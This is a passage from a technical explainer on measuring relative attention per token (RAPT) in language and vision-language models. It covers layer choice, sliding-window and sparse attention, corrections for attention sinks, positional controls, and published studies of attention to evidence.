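| Upper third | 64.8 | Top 4 heads | 66.5 |
| Lower third | 64.1 | Top 8 heads | 66.4 |
| All layers | 63.9 | Maximum | 65.8 |

Kang and colleagues report an interval of 65.7 to 67.4 for the default setting. The scores for all four ways of pooling the heads fall inside it, and those for the other three layer ranges fall below it. Standard training without the signal scored 62.8, so using all layers would have eliminated most of their improvement.

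This is indirect evidence about RAPT, because it measures how useful the signal is for training, not how accurately it describes the model's attention. It also doesn't mean the heads are alike. When attention to the image peaked, ten heads accounted for 34% of it before the reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards. For a single summary number, the layer range seems to deserve more thought than the choice between the mean and the top few heads, and convenience alone is a poor reason to default to all layers.

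### Sliding windows, sparse attention and linear attention

So far, every layer has let the query position attend to all earlier tokens. Many current models restrict this in some layers to save time and memory.

In a sliding-window layer, a position can attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it. With a window of 512 tokens, n is 512, and the last token of the example prompt can attend to the 100 tokens of the question and the last 412 tokens of the document. The instructions are outside the window, so their share of the visible tokens is zero. RAPT divides by that share, so it is undefined for the instructions in that layer.

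Using n = 1,000 for a sliding-window layer gives misleading results. If the attention were even over the window, the document would score 1.15, the question 1.95 and the instructions 0, when the first two should score exactly 1. Averaging over all layers distorts the scores further. Google's Gemma 3 models have five sliding-window layers for every full one, so instructions with a RAPT of 2.5 in the full layers would drop to 0.42 if the average counted the sliding-window layers as zeros. It is better to report the two kinds of layer separately. Some software keeps only the window's keys in the cache, so the returned row is shorter than the prompt and the section positions have to shift to match.

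Other models divide the sequence into fixed chunks, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens in its own chunk. With chunks of 512 tokens, the last prompt token can attend to 488 tokens. The count rises to 512 at position 1,024 and drops to 1 at position 1,025, where a new chunk starts. A mean over generated tokens therefore requires a separate count, for each generated token, of the tokens it can attend to.

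Sparse attention selects tokens by their content. The method in *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025), for example, skips blocks of tokens whose contribution looks negligible. This makes it less obvious whether n should count all the tokens or only those the layer keeps. Suppose a layer keeps 256 of the 1,000 tokens, 64 of them from the document, and the document's share is 0.20. Its RAPT is 0.29 if n counts all 1,000 tokens, and 0.20/(64/256), or 0.8, if n counts only the tokens kept.

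The figure of 0.29 is more informative, because the layer could have selected any token, and leaving out most of the document is part of how it distributed its attention. A sliding window excludes tokens regardless of their content, so those tokens should not count. Running a sparse model in eager mode may also restore weights that the sparse method would have skipped, so the figure would describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the answer.

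Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights. They add information from each key and value to a fixed-size matrix, then use the query to read from it. In the simplest version, one can still calculate each token's contribution, and the contributions are positive and sum to 1. Many newer versions fade or overwrite older information, or leave out the normalisation. The contributions can then be negative or sum to another number, so 1/n is no longer a meaningful baseline.

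Models such as MiniMax-Text-01 combine linear layers with softmax layers, and RAPT covers only the softmax ones. If 12 of a model's 48 layers use softmax, the curve has 12 points, and the other 36 layers can carry information from the document without affecting the curve at that depth. A low RAPT is therefore weaker evidence in such a model than in one that uses softmax throughout.

### Checks and reporting

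The weights in each row should sum to 1, and any token that comes after the query position, falls outside the attention window or was added as padding should have a weight of zero. Hugging Face warns that a custom attention function without a matching mask function can silently skip this masking. Dropout randomly zeroes some weights during training, so the rows won't sum to 1 unless it is switched off.

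In some models, a head's attention weights on the tokens can sum to less than 1. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. The results then need a separate line for the missing weight.

The standard method also loses accuracy by rounding attention weights to a 16-bit format called bf16 before storing them. Volodichev and colleagues accumulate their totals in 32-bit numbers instead, and found that these totals were a thousand to ten thousand times more accurate than totals from the stored weights. Adding the stored weights in bf16 can introduce further error. Near 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding a weight of 0.0003 to a running total of 0.5 would not change the total. Converting the weights to 32 bits before adding them prevents this further error, but doesn't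 undo the initial rounding.

The mean RAPT, weighted by token share, should be 1. This confirms that the sections cover every token once, but not that n is right. The incorrect figures for the 512-token window also have a weighted mean of 1 (0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 1.95 = 1). A better test is to replace the model's attention weights with even ones over the visible tokens and run the same code. Every visible section should then score 1 in every layer. It also helps to check that the model predicts nearly the same next-token probabilities in eager mode as in the fast mode.

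A published figure should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The example could be reported as "Document RAPT 0.29 (attention share 0.20; 700 of 1,000 tokens), last prompt token, mean over 8 heads and all 12 layers, full softmax attention in every layer, template tokens counted with the instructions, one prompt." With several prompts, the report must also give their number, the spread of the results and the order of averaging. The attention share and the token counts are the most useful details because they let a reader recalculate the figure against a different baseline.

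## Correcting for attention that follows position and not content

In a trained model, a few tokens draw a large part of the attention in almost any text because of their position or type. Suppose that the first token of the 1,000-token prompt receives 0.40 of the attention, averaged over heads (a little below the 0.45 of the earlier example). The other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.60, so their mean RAPT is about 0.6. A document that scores 0.6 in this prompt is therefore ordinary, although its score could be mistaken for a sign of neglect.

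### Where unneeded attention goes

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found an early case of this in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage contained two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received over half of all the attention. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would have given them 2/128 of the total, so their RAPT was above 32.

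Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and from words that are not nouns it attends mostly to separators. They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's output. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators had very little effect. Another possible explanation was that the separators collected a summary of the passage for other heads to read. This would require broad attention from the separators to the text, but more than 90% of that attention went to the separators themselves.

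In models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to save memory by caching only the latest 1,024 tokens. On a long book, Llama-2-13B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. With those four tokens replaced by line breaks, it was still only 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

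Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes a head distribute all its weight even when no token matches its query well. Training can easily make the first token a sink because every later position can attend to it. Attending to a token adds little to the head's output if the token's value vector is small, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

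In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that large models benefit from attention sinks. Each round of attention mixes the vectors of different positions, and too many rounds would make them hard to tell apart. Sinks slow the mixing. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors without the start token.

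Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. On a typical prompt, almost 80% of the largest model's attention went to the start token, so the other tokens had a mean RAPT of about 0.2.

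*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention must produce a sink on one kind of task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a head attended to ordinary tokens at the other positions, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the head then couldn't output their average at the trigger. A one-layer model that solves the task must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink.

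However, sinks don't all arise in the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and notes that each of them is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink. Correcting for sinks therefore requires looking for them in the model being studied.

### Models that can attend to nothing

Some newer designs let a head output almost nothing without a sink. The simplest, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls off-by-one attention, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. In the earlier three-token example, the scores at "creature" were 2, 3 and 1, and their exponentials added up to 30.19. With the extra 1, the weights would sum to 30.19/31.19, or 0.97. Scores of −7, −6 and −8 produce the same weights as 2, 3 and 1 under ordinary softmax, but with the extra 1 they would sum to 0.004.

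The learned term in the gpt-oss models works the same way, and MiMo-V2-Flash has one too, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The weight that goes to this extra term affects RAPT as a sink does. If the term takes 0.40 of the weight, the real tokens share 0.60 and their mean RAPT is 0.6. These models therefore need a correction too, even if no token stands out in a plot.

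In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the query position. When the gate is closed, the head adds nothing, wherever it attends. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% without the gate to 4.8% with it, so the mean RAPT of all the other tokens rose from about 0.53 to 0.95. Comparing the uncorrected figures could suggest that the gated model attends nearly 80% more to its document, even if both models divide their attention among the ordinary tokens in exactly the same way.

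Gates also make attention weights less informative about which heads are active. In a model with a sink, a large weight on the first token is a sign that the head is idle, but a head in a gated model can put all its attention on the document while its gate is nearly shut. RAPT counts such a head like any other. An average that weights heads by the size of their gates would be a sensible addition to the plain average.

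A model described as "gated" may still have an attention sink. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models of 10 million to 350 million parameters and found that the sink disappears if the query controls the gate, but stays if the gate depends only on each value vector.

### Correcting the example

The first token of the example prompt belongs to the system instructions and receives 0.40 of the total attention, out of the instructions' 0.50. Excluding it removes one token and 0.40 of attention from the instructions, and dividing each section's remaining share by 0.60 makes the shares sum to 1 again. The instructions then have 199 of 999 tokens and an attention share of 0.10/0.60, or 0.167, so their RAPT is 0.167/0.199 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the document and 5.0 for the question.

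| Treatment of the first token | Instructions | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted with the instructions | 2.5 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| Its own section (RAPT 400), others not rescaled | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| Left out, others rescaled | 0.84 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| Reset to the average, others rescaled | 0.84 | 0.48 | 5.0 |

The instructions go from well above the even rate to below it because of one token out of 200. A claim that the model "attends closely to its instructions" would have depended on that token. The question gets 10.5 times as much attention per token as the document under every treatment, because neither section contains the sink and any rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

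In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model which of two responses is better, then use the attention from its one-letter answer to decide how much each token of the responses should count in later training. Each token needs a training weight, so they reset the first token of each response instead of dropping it. They give it the average weight, 1 divided by the length of the response, and rescale the rest.

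For sections without the sink, dropping and resetting give the same RAPT. In the section that contains it, resetting adds one token with a RAPT of 1 to the average. This barely changes the average in a section of 200 tokens, but it matters in a very short one. If a five-token section consists of the sink and four tokens with a RAPT of 0.2 each, dropping the sink gives 0.2 and resetting it gives 0.36. Dropping is the better default because resetting includes an unmeasured value in the average.

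Both corrections discard how much attention went to the sink. If a second prompt raised the first token's weight from 0.40 to 0.90 and left the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the corrected figures would stay at 0.84, 0.48 and 5.0, although the heads would attend far less to the rest of the prompt. It is therefore best to report both versions with the sink's share, as in "instructions 2.5 with the first token, 0.84 without it; first token's share 0.40".

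Rescaling also makes the result depend, once again, on whether heads are averaged before or after the correction. Suppose one head puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink and 0.02 on the document, and another puts 0.10 on the sink, 0.18 on the document and 0.72 elsewhere. Averaging first gives the document 0.10 and the sink 0.54, so the document's corrected share is 0.10/0.46 = 0.22 and its RAPT is 0.31. Correcting each head first gives shares of 1.00 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.60 and a RAPT of 0.86. The second method gives a head that attends almost entirely to the sink as much weight as one that attends mostly to other tokens, so averaging should normally come first.

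### Finding the sinks

Leaving out the first token may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues found that restoring one initial token to the cache of Llama-2-7B lowered its perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and restoring four lowered it to 9.59, which suggests that several tokens act as attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks across 11 model families. They arise mostly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

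The responses that Huang and colleagues reset were in the middle of a longer prompt. In one model, their first tokens still drew 12.55% of the attention, compared with 3.35% for the second token. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that refine a whole passage over many steps, and finds that the sinks can move or vanish between steps.

The first token's attention weight also varies by layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B this weight starts low and jumps at around layer 2. The document's uncorrected RAPT would tend to fall there even if the model's treatment of the document had not changed, so the correction should use each layer's own sink weights.

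Dropping every token with a high weight would be circular, since it would also remove the sentence with the meeting date if the model attended to it strongly. A good way to tell whether a token's weight comes from its position or its content is to follow the line-break test, replacing the token or changing the question to see whether the weight stays.

Removing the start token from the prompt itself is a bad idea, because the attention weights would then come from a model that no longer works properly. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start token always in first position. When they ran these models without it, the sink disappeared, but the prediction error (the loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

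Dropping the first token from the calculation carries little risk of losing information about the prompt. That token can attend only to itself, so its keys and values are the same in every prompt that begins with it. A sink later in the prompt can attend to the text before it and may hold some of that text's content, which is a good reason to list such sinks separately before discarding them.

### Nearness, the middle of the prompt and punctuation

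Even without sinks, models tend to attend more to recent tokens. In the example, the question comes just before the position that supplies the weights, so its corrected RAPT of 5.0 reflects both its content and its closeness to that position.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured the effect of position in vision-language models, whose image tokens run row by row from the top. Attention from the text rose steeply towards the end of the sequence, so the bottom of the image received more than the top. Blank padding around images also drew a lot of attention. The researchers treat the attention to each image token as the product of a position factor and a content factor. To estimate the position factor, they average the attention at each position over many images and fit a smooth exponential curve. Dividing the attention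 by this curve leaves the content factor. They also set the padding's attention to zero.

They tested the result by keeping only the 128 image tokens with the highest scores and measuring the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on ten benchmarks. The correction improved accuracy for all six selection methods they tried. The largest gain was from 59.6% to 62.5%, compared with 63.1% when all the tokens were kept, and the smallest was 0.4 points. This is decent evidence that corrected attention is a better guide to useful tokens, although the test combines the correction for position with the one for padding.

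The method assumes that useful content is equally common at every position. If photographs tend to show their main subject in the lower half, the average attention for those positions is higher partly because of content, and dividing by it removes some attention that did follow content. The problem is severe for prompts because the question nearly always comes last and nearly always matters, so no average over ordinary prompts can separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

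Position also affects whether a model finds a fact. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, summarise earlier tests in which models answered well when the fact was near either end of the context and poorly when it was in the middle. Those tests measured accuracy, so they don't establish that attention follows the same U-shaped pattern. They also trained four models of about one million parameters, each with a different attention design, and measured the first token's share of attention and the difference in recall between late and early facts. The two varied independently. Models this small are weak evidence about large ones, and gating didn't even remove the sink at that size, but the result suggests that correcting for the sink may not correct for position.

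Punctuation is a third influence. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's deepest layers often attend to full stops and commas. Suppose 100 of the document's 700 tokens are punctuation marks and receive 0.08 of its 0.20 share of attention. Their RAPT is 0.8, while the other 600 tokens score 0.2. A document with more punctuation, such as a table with many separators, could therefore score higher than plain prose for reasons unrelated to its content.

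Reporting punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" as a separate group is safer than excluding them, because a full stop, like an attention sink later in the input, may hold information from the text before it.

### How much of the pattern belongs to the text

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found that most of what remains after correcting for position depends on the text rather than the model. They ran 67 open models, from 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents of 17 kinds. For each token, they averaged the attention it received over all query positions and heads, after multiplying each attention weight by the size of what the head writes from that token. This reduces the influence of sinks, whose value vectors are small. They then removed the average trend with position and calculated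 the correlation between the models' rankings of the tokens in the same text, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison of token rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One model and the consensus of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 0.76 |
| A model and its own instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| One model and the consensus on a different document | 0.02 |

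The near-zero figure in the last row means that the agreement depends on the particular document, not on a general shape that all attention has. Plain attention weights, without the adjustment for what each head writes, gave almost the same agreement (0.86). Leaving out punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly, so punctuation doesn't explain it. When Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the shared ranking from properties of the words, grammatical role was the best single predictor, ahead of surface form, predictability and frequency. All the properties together reached a correlation of only 0.52, so much of the ranking has no simple explanation yet.

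Their explanation is that the ranking partly tracks how strongly each token affects the model's predictions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two had a correlation of 0.64. Models that predict text well have to respond to roughly the same tokens, so they attend similarly. Consistent with this, Pythia-410M's agreement with other models was near zero at the start of training and 0.84 at the end.

How attention divides among heads, by contrast, is specific to the model. The profile over heads from one document correlated at 0.95 with the same model's average over other documents, but profiles from models with different architectures correlated at only 0.37 when heads were grouped by depth.

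Given the study's results, almost any competent model would probably rank the date sentence in the example document highly. A RAPT of 2 for that sentence is therefore not enough to conclude that a particular model has learned to pick out dates. The figure would be informative about that model only if it differed from other models' figures on the same text.

The study is a limited guide to RAPT. Two models can rank the tokens identically and still give a whole section very different shares of attention. The study's averages cover every query position, while a prompt measurement often uses only the last one, where the model is about to answer a particular question. The documents were also mostly ordinary English text of at most 2,048 tokens, without system instructions that compete with a user's question for attention.

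### Controls, from the cheapest to the most expensive

The simplest way to test whether a section's position explains its figure is to move the section and measure again. Both measurements need correcting for the sink, because whichever section comes first will contain it. If the document moved ahead of the instructions, its uncorrected RAPT would rise from 0.29 to 0.86 and that of the instructions would fall from 2.5 to 0.50, even if the model attended to the rest of both texts as before. If the document's corrected figure stays near 0.48 after the move, its position probably doesn't explain the figure.

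Huang and colleagues do something similar when they present the two responses in both orders and average the attention. When the goal is measurement, reporting each order separately is also useful, because an average can hide a large difference between them. However, moving a section changes what its tokens can attend to, and a model trained with instructions at the top may treat them differently when they appear elsewhere.

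The second control replaces the section with filler of the same length in the same place. If 700 tokens of an unrelated report also score 0.48, the document's figure reflects its length, its position and its being ordinary text, and can't support a claim about its content. The filler should resemble the original in style and punctuation. Random tokens are a poor choice because models distribute attention differently over nonsense. In tests by Maiorca and colleagues, agreement among the Pythia models fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.60 on random tokens.

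A third control keeps the document and changes the question to one that needs nothing from it, such as a simple sum, padded to the same length. Subtracting the attention under this neutral question removes whatever the document would attract under any question. The document comes first, so its keys and values are identical in both runs, and any difference must come from the question. With invented shares:

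| | Real question | Neutral question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date sentence (20 tokens) | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Rest of the document (680 tokens) | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Whole document | 0.20 | 0.18 | +0.02 |

The document's RAPT hardly changes, from 0.26 to 0.29, but the date sentence's rises from 0.5 to 2. Most of the attention to the document would be there whatever the question, and the part that depends on the question falls on the sentence with the answer. The differences sum to zero over the whole prompt, so they are no longer RAPT values and 1 has no special meaning for them. Every neutral question is about something, so a fair baseline needs an average over several. An easy question may also leave more heads idle, which would raise the sink's share and lower all the others, so the subtraction should come after the sink correction.

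The control that takes the most compute runs other models on the same text to rule out that the pattern comes from the text. Different models split text into different tokens, so Maiorca and colleagues assign each token's value to the characters it covers and compare the values by character. A full set of 67 models is unnecessary, since agreement averaged 0.76 with a single other model and was 0.84 with the consensus of five, and the remaining models added only about 0.02.

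The choice of comparison models depends on the claim. Comparison models should come from several other developers if the claim is about one company's model. If the claim is that instruction tuning changed where a model attends, the comparison should be with the same model before tuning. The correlation between the two versions is typically 0.97, so the change will usually be small and take many prompts to detect.

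## What published measurements have found

Most measurements of attention per token come from question answering, because some datasets mark the sentence or image region that contains the answer. Researchers can compare attention on this evidence with attention on the surrounding material, for both correct and incorrect answers.

### Evidence sentences in text

In *SelfElicit*, Liu and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from four datasets. Each question came with a passage. They measured attention as the model produced the first token of its answer. In HotpotQA, where many questions combine facts from two sentences, annotators had marked the supporting sentences. For NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the researchers counted any sentence containing a correct answer as evidence.

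In the deeper layers, evidence sentences got much more attention per token than the rest of the passage, even when the model answered wrongly. These are averages, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers followed the pattern.

The researchers measure how well attention separates evidence from other sentences using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen other sentence. Multiplied by 100, it is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so RAPT and plain attention per token have the same AUROC within one prompt. The results were 85 to 91 on HotpotQA and 69 to 73 on TriviaQA, where a passage often contains several acceptable answers and the model tends to attend to only one.

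The highlighting method averages each sentence's attention over the later half of the layers and puts text markers around the highest-scoring sentences. It then asks the question again, with an added instruction to read the marked sentences carefully. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

| Treatment | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 58.9 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 60.4 |
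| Whole passage marked | 60.7 |
| Sentences the model copied out as evidence | 66.3 |
| Sentences chosen by attention | 68.5 |

Scores for most other combinations of model and dataset improved by less. Llama-3.1-70B's score on HotpotQA rose from 71.8 to 75.9, and Mistral-7B's score on NewsQA fell from 61.4 to 60.6.

Marking the whole passage tests the markers and the new instruction without any selection, and it accounts for only 1.8 of the 9.6 points. There was no test that marked the same number of random sentences. The closest substitute is a comparison of layers, apparently on a different sample, since the standard method scores 64.86 there. Choosing sentences by attention in the first quarter of the layers scored 61.86, even though its AUROC was only 59. The standard method's far better selection added just 3 points to that. However, attention in early layers is probably flatter, so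 the early-layer version may have marked most of the passage.

Highlighting also shortened Mistral-7B's answers, from an average of 24 tokens to 16. Its token F1 on HotpotQA, which penalises extra words, rose by 16 points, while exact match rose by 3.9. Several exact-match scores are higher than the corresponding F1, which would be impossible if only word-for-word matches counted, so the exact-match scoring must be fairly lenient. Exact match is therefore the better guide to whether the model found the right fact.

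### Evidence regions in images

*Seeing but Not Believing* applies the same approach to questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. Annotators had drawn boxes around the evidence, so Liu and colleagues could label each image token as evidence or not.

Image tokens had a lower RAPT than text tokens throughout, though the image's share of attention grew in the deeper layers. In the example images, the first layer attended almost evenly across the image, layers 6 to 11 attended to it very little, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that usually contained the evidence. As with text, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence even when the model's answer was wrong, which the paper calls "seeing but not believing".

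The layers that locate evidence best differ between models, so the researchers select them by AUROC. They run a model on 100 annotated examples from one dataset, TextVQA, calculate the AUROC of each layer's attention, and keep the top 10% of layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 18, 22 and 24 out of 28. The table gives the AUROC of the attention averaged over different layers, as a mean over four datasets:

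| Layers averaged | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA 7B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 75.9 | 61.8 |
| First half | 59.4 | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| Later half | 79.5 | 78.0 | 68.1 |
| Selected | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

The 100 examples came from TextVQA, so the other three datasets are the fairer test. Qwen's selected layers scored higher than the later half on those too, for example 86.0 to 80.0 on document questions. The full method also removes isolated bright patches and smooths the map, which may account for some of the difference.

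The method uses the map to darken the parts of the image that received little attention, then gives the model the same question again. Exact match rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. It rose from 73.4 to 78.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.5 to 49.6 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The images for LLaVA-NeXT were darkened using Qwen's attention.

The prompt also changed, with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. A control prompt with only an instruction to focus on relevant evidence changed exact match by less than one point, but it did not include the restriction to words in the picture. The appearance of the highlighting also mattered. Leaving out the smoothing lowered the score by 5.1 points, about twice as much as leaving out the layer selection.

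### Text against images, sound and other inputs

Wu and colleagues compared text with five other kinds of input in their study of text dominance. The table gives the MDI (the attention per text token divided by the attention per non-text token) and the text's RAPT in the last two layers.

| Input and model | MDI, first two layers | MDI, middle two | MDI, last two | Text RAPT, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
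| Image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 14.24 |
| Image, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 3.36 |
| Video, VideoLLaMA3-7B | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.02 | 3.24 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Time series, ChatTS-14B | 1.52 | 4.37 | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| Graph, GraphGPT-7B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Despite the MDI of 157.53, the video still gets 50.9% of the attention in the last two layers, spread over more than 2,000 tokens.

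This study and *Seeing but Not Believing* seem to disagree about depth. Both examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Wu and colleagues find that the image's share of attention falls from 82.5% in the first two layers to 40.5% in the middle two and 28.4% in the last two. The choice of layers explains some of the disagreement. Attention in the first layer is nearly even over the image, so it is a misleading starting point. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three layers that locate evidence best all fall between the middle pair and the last pair. The studies also used different questions, and one measured attention at the start of the answer while the other averaged it over the whole answer.

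Attention sinks are another possible cause, since neither paper describes correcting for them. The first token usually counts as text. In Llama-2-7B, from which LLaVA-1.5-7B descends, that token's attention weight jumps at around layer 2, and a similar jump in LLaVA would raise the text's share. In LLaVA's last two layers, the text gets 0.716 of all attention. Suppose a sink takes 0.50 of all attention (an invented figure), leaving 0.216 for the rest of the text. Based on the average shares and token counts, the text gets 12.4 times as much attention per token as the image if the sink is included and 3.8 times as much if it is excluded.

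Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance mainly to redundancy. Images, video and sound produce many tokens with overlapping content, so each token receives little attention. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens up to ten times and left the text unchanged. In the last two layers, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 8.70 for audio, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. The graph model normally attends more to each of its few, information-dense graph tokens than to each text token, but with ten copies of the graph tokens it attended more to each text token.

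The experiment shows that MDI depends on the number of tokens, but spreading attention over more tokens doesn't by itself explain why. If a head's input contained ten exact copies of the audio, the weight of every token, including the text tokens, would fall by the same factor, so the head's MDI would stay the same.

Averaging over heads can still raise the MDI. Suppose there are 100 text tokens and 100 audio tokens, and one head gives the audio 0.9 of its attention while another gives it 0.1. The MDI of their average is 1. With ten copies of the audio, those shares rise to 0.989 and 0.526, and the MDI of the average rises to 3.2, although the attention to each audio token relative to each text token is unchanged within each head. Some of the published rise may come from this. The copies also sit at new positions, which the paper acknowledges could matter.

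The image could still matter when MDI was high. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B into five groups by MDI and asked them again without the image. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest MDI and rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest. The image therefore mattered most where its tokens got the least attention relative to text. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, so the groups may be as small as 20 questions, and the result needs repeating on a larger set.

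The MDI also reveals little about which tokens get the attention. Removing 90% of the image tokens at random lowered LLaVA's MDI in the last two layers from 15.63 to 3.49 and its accuracy from 33.23% to 30.29%. Keeping only the 10% that the image encoder attended to most gave nearly the same MDI, 3.46, but an accuracy of 33.70%.

A similar test with video used the language model's own attention. Keeping the half of the video tokens with the most attention gave 64% accuracy on 2,000 questions, compared with 58% for a random half and 61% for the whole video. The comparison with the random half is the best evidence in these studies that attention picks out useful tokens, because both selections kept the same number of tokens.

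### More attention with a wrong answer

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, studied a task in which attention to the relevant text is associated with failure. Each prompt has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the right answer is always yes, even if X is false. Models often answer no when X is false because they check whether X is true.

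For ten models and 500 false claims, they measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on X, averaged over all heads and layers:

| Model | Share, right answers | Share, wrong answers | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 292 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 202 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 318 |

The share was significantly higher for wrong answers in nine of the ten models, all but Llama 3.2 3B. The difference remained significant in the same nine models when Nguyen and Salim fitted a regression that holds the claim's token count fixed. Because the rest of the prompt hardly varies, this corrects for the claim's length in much the same way as dividing by token share. It doesn't rule out a change in the sink, because the study reports only the claim's share.

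The behavioural evidence makes fact-checking a plausible explanation. On false claims, answers whose written reasoning checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs, including "believe" and "think". Reducing attention to the claim while the model answered raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.9% to 82.4% on true and false claims combined, but none of the other nine models clearly improved.

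### Three ways to read the results

Attention is useful for finding relevant material, but a model can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. When models chose a wrong option, they attended to it about as much as to the correct one. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about zero between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct, over 3,090 items, but it didn't measure whether the attention fell on the evidence.

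Liu and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model perceives the evidence but doesn't use it. Attention alone can't establish this, because a head can attend to a region whose vectors don't contain the needed fact. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested for the fact directly in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked two vision-language models about the colour, material or shape of objects, and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to detect the right answer in the image tokens. When the model answered wrongly, the probe still found the evidence in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

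A probe can guess correctly from unrelated cues, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds by checking how the probe behaves when the relevant part of the image is made easier or harder to see. The lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. This result supports the description "encoded but not used successfully". It doesn't show whether the evidence never reached the answer or reached it but was outweighed by something else.

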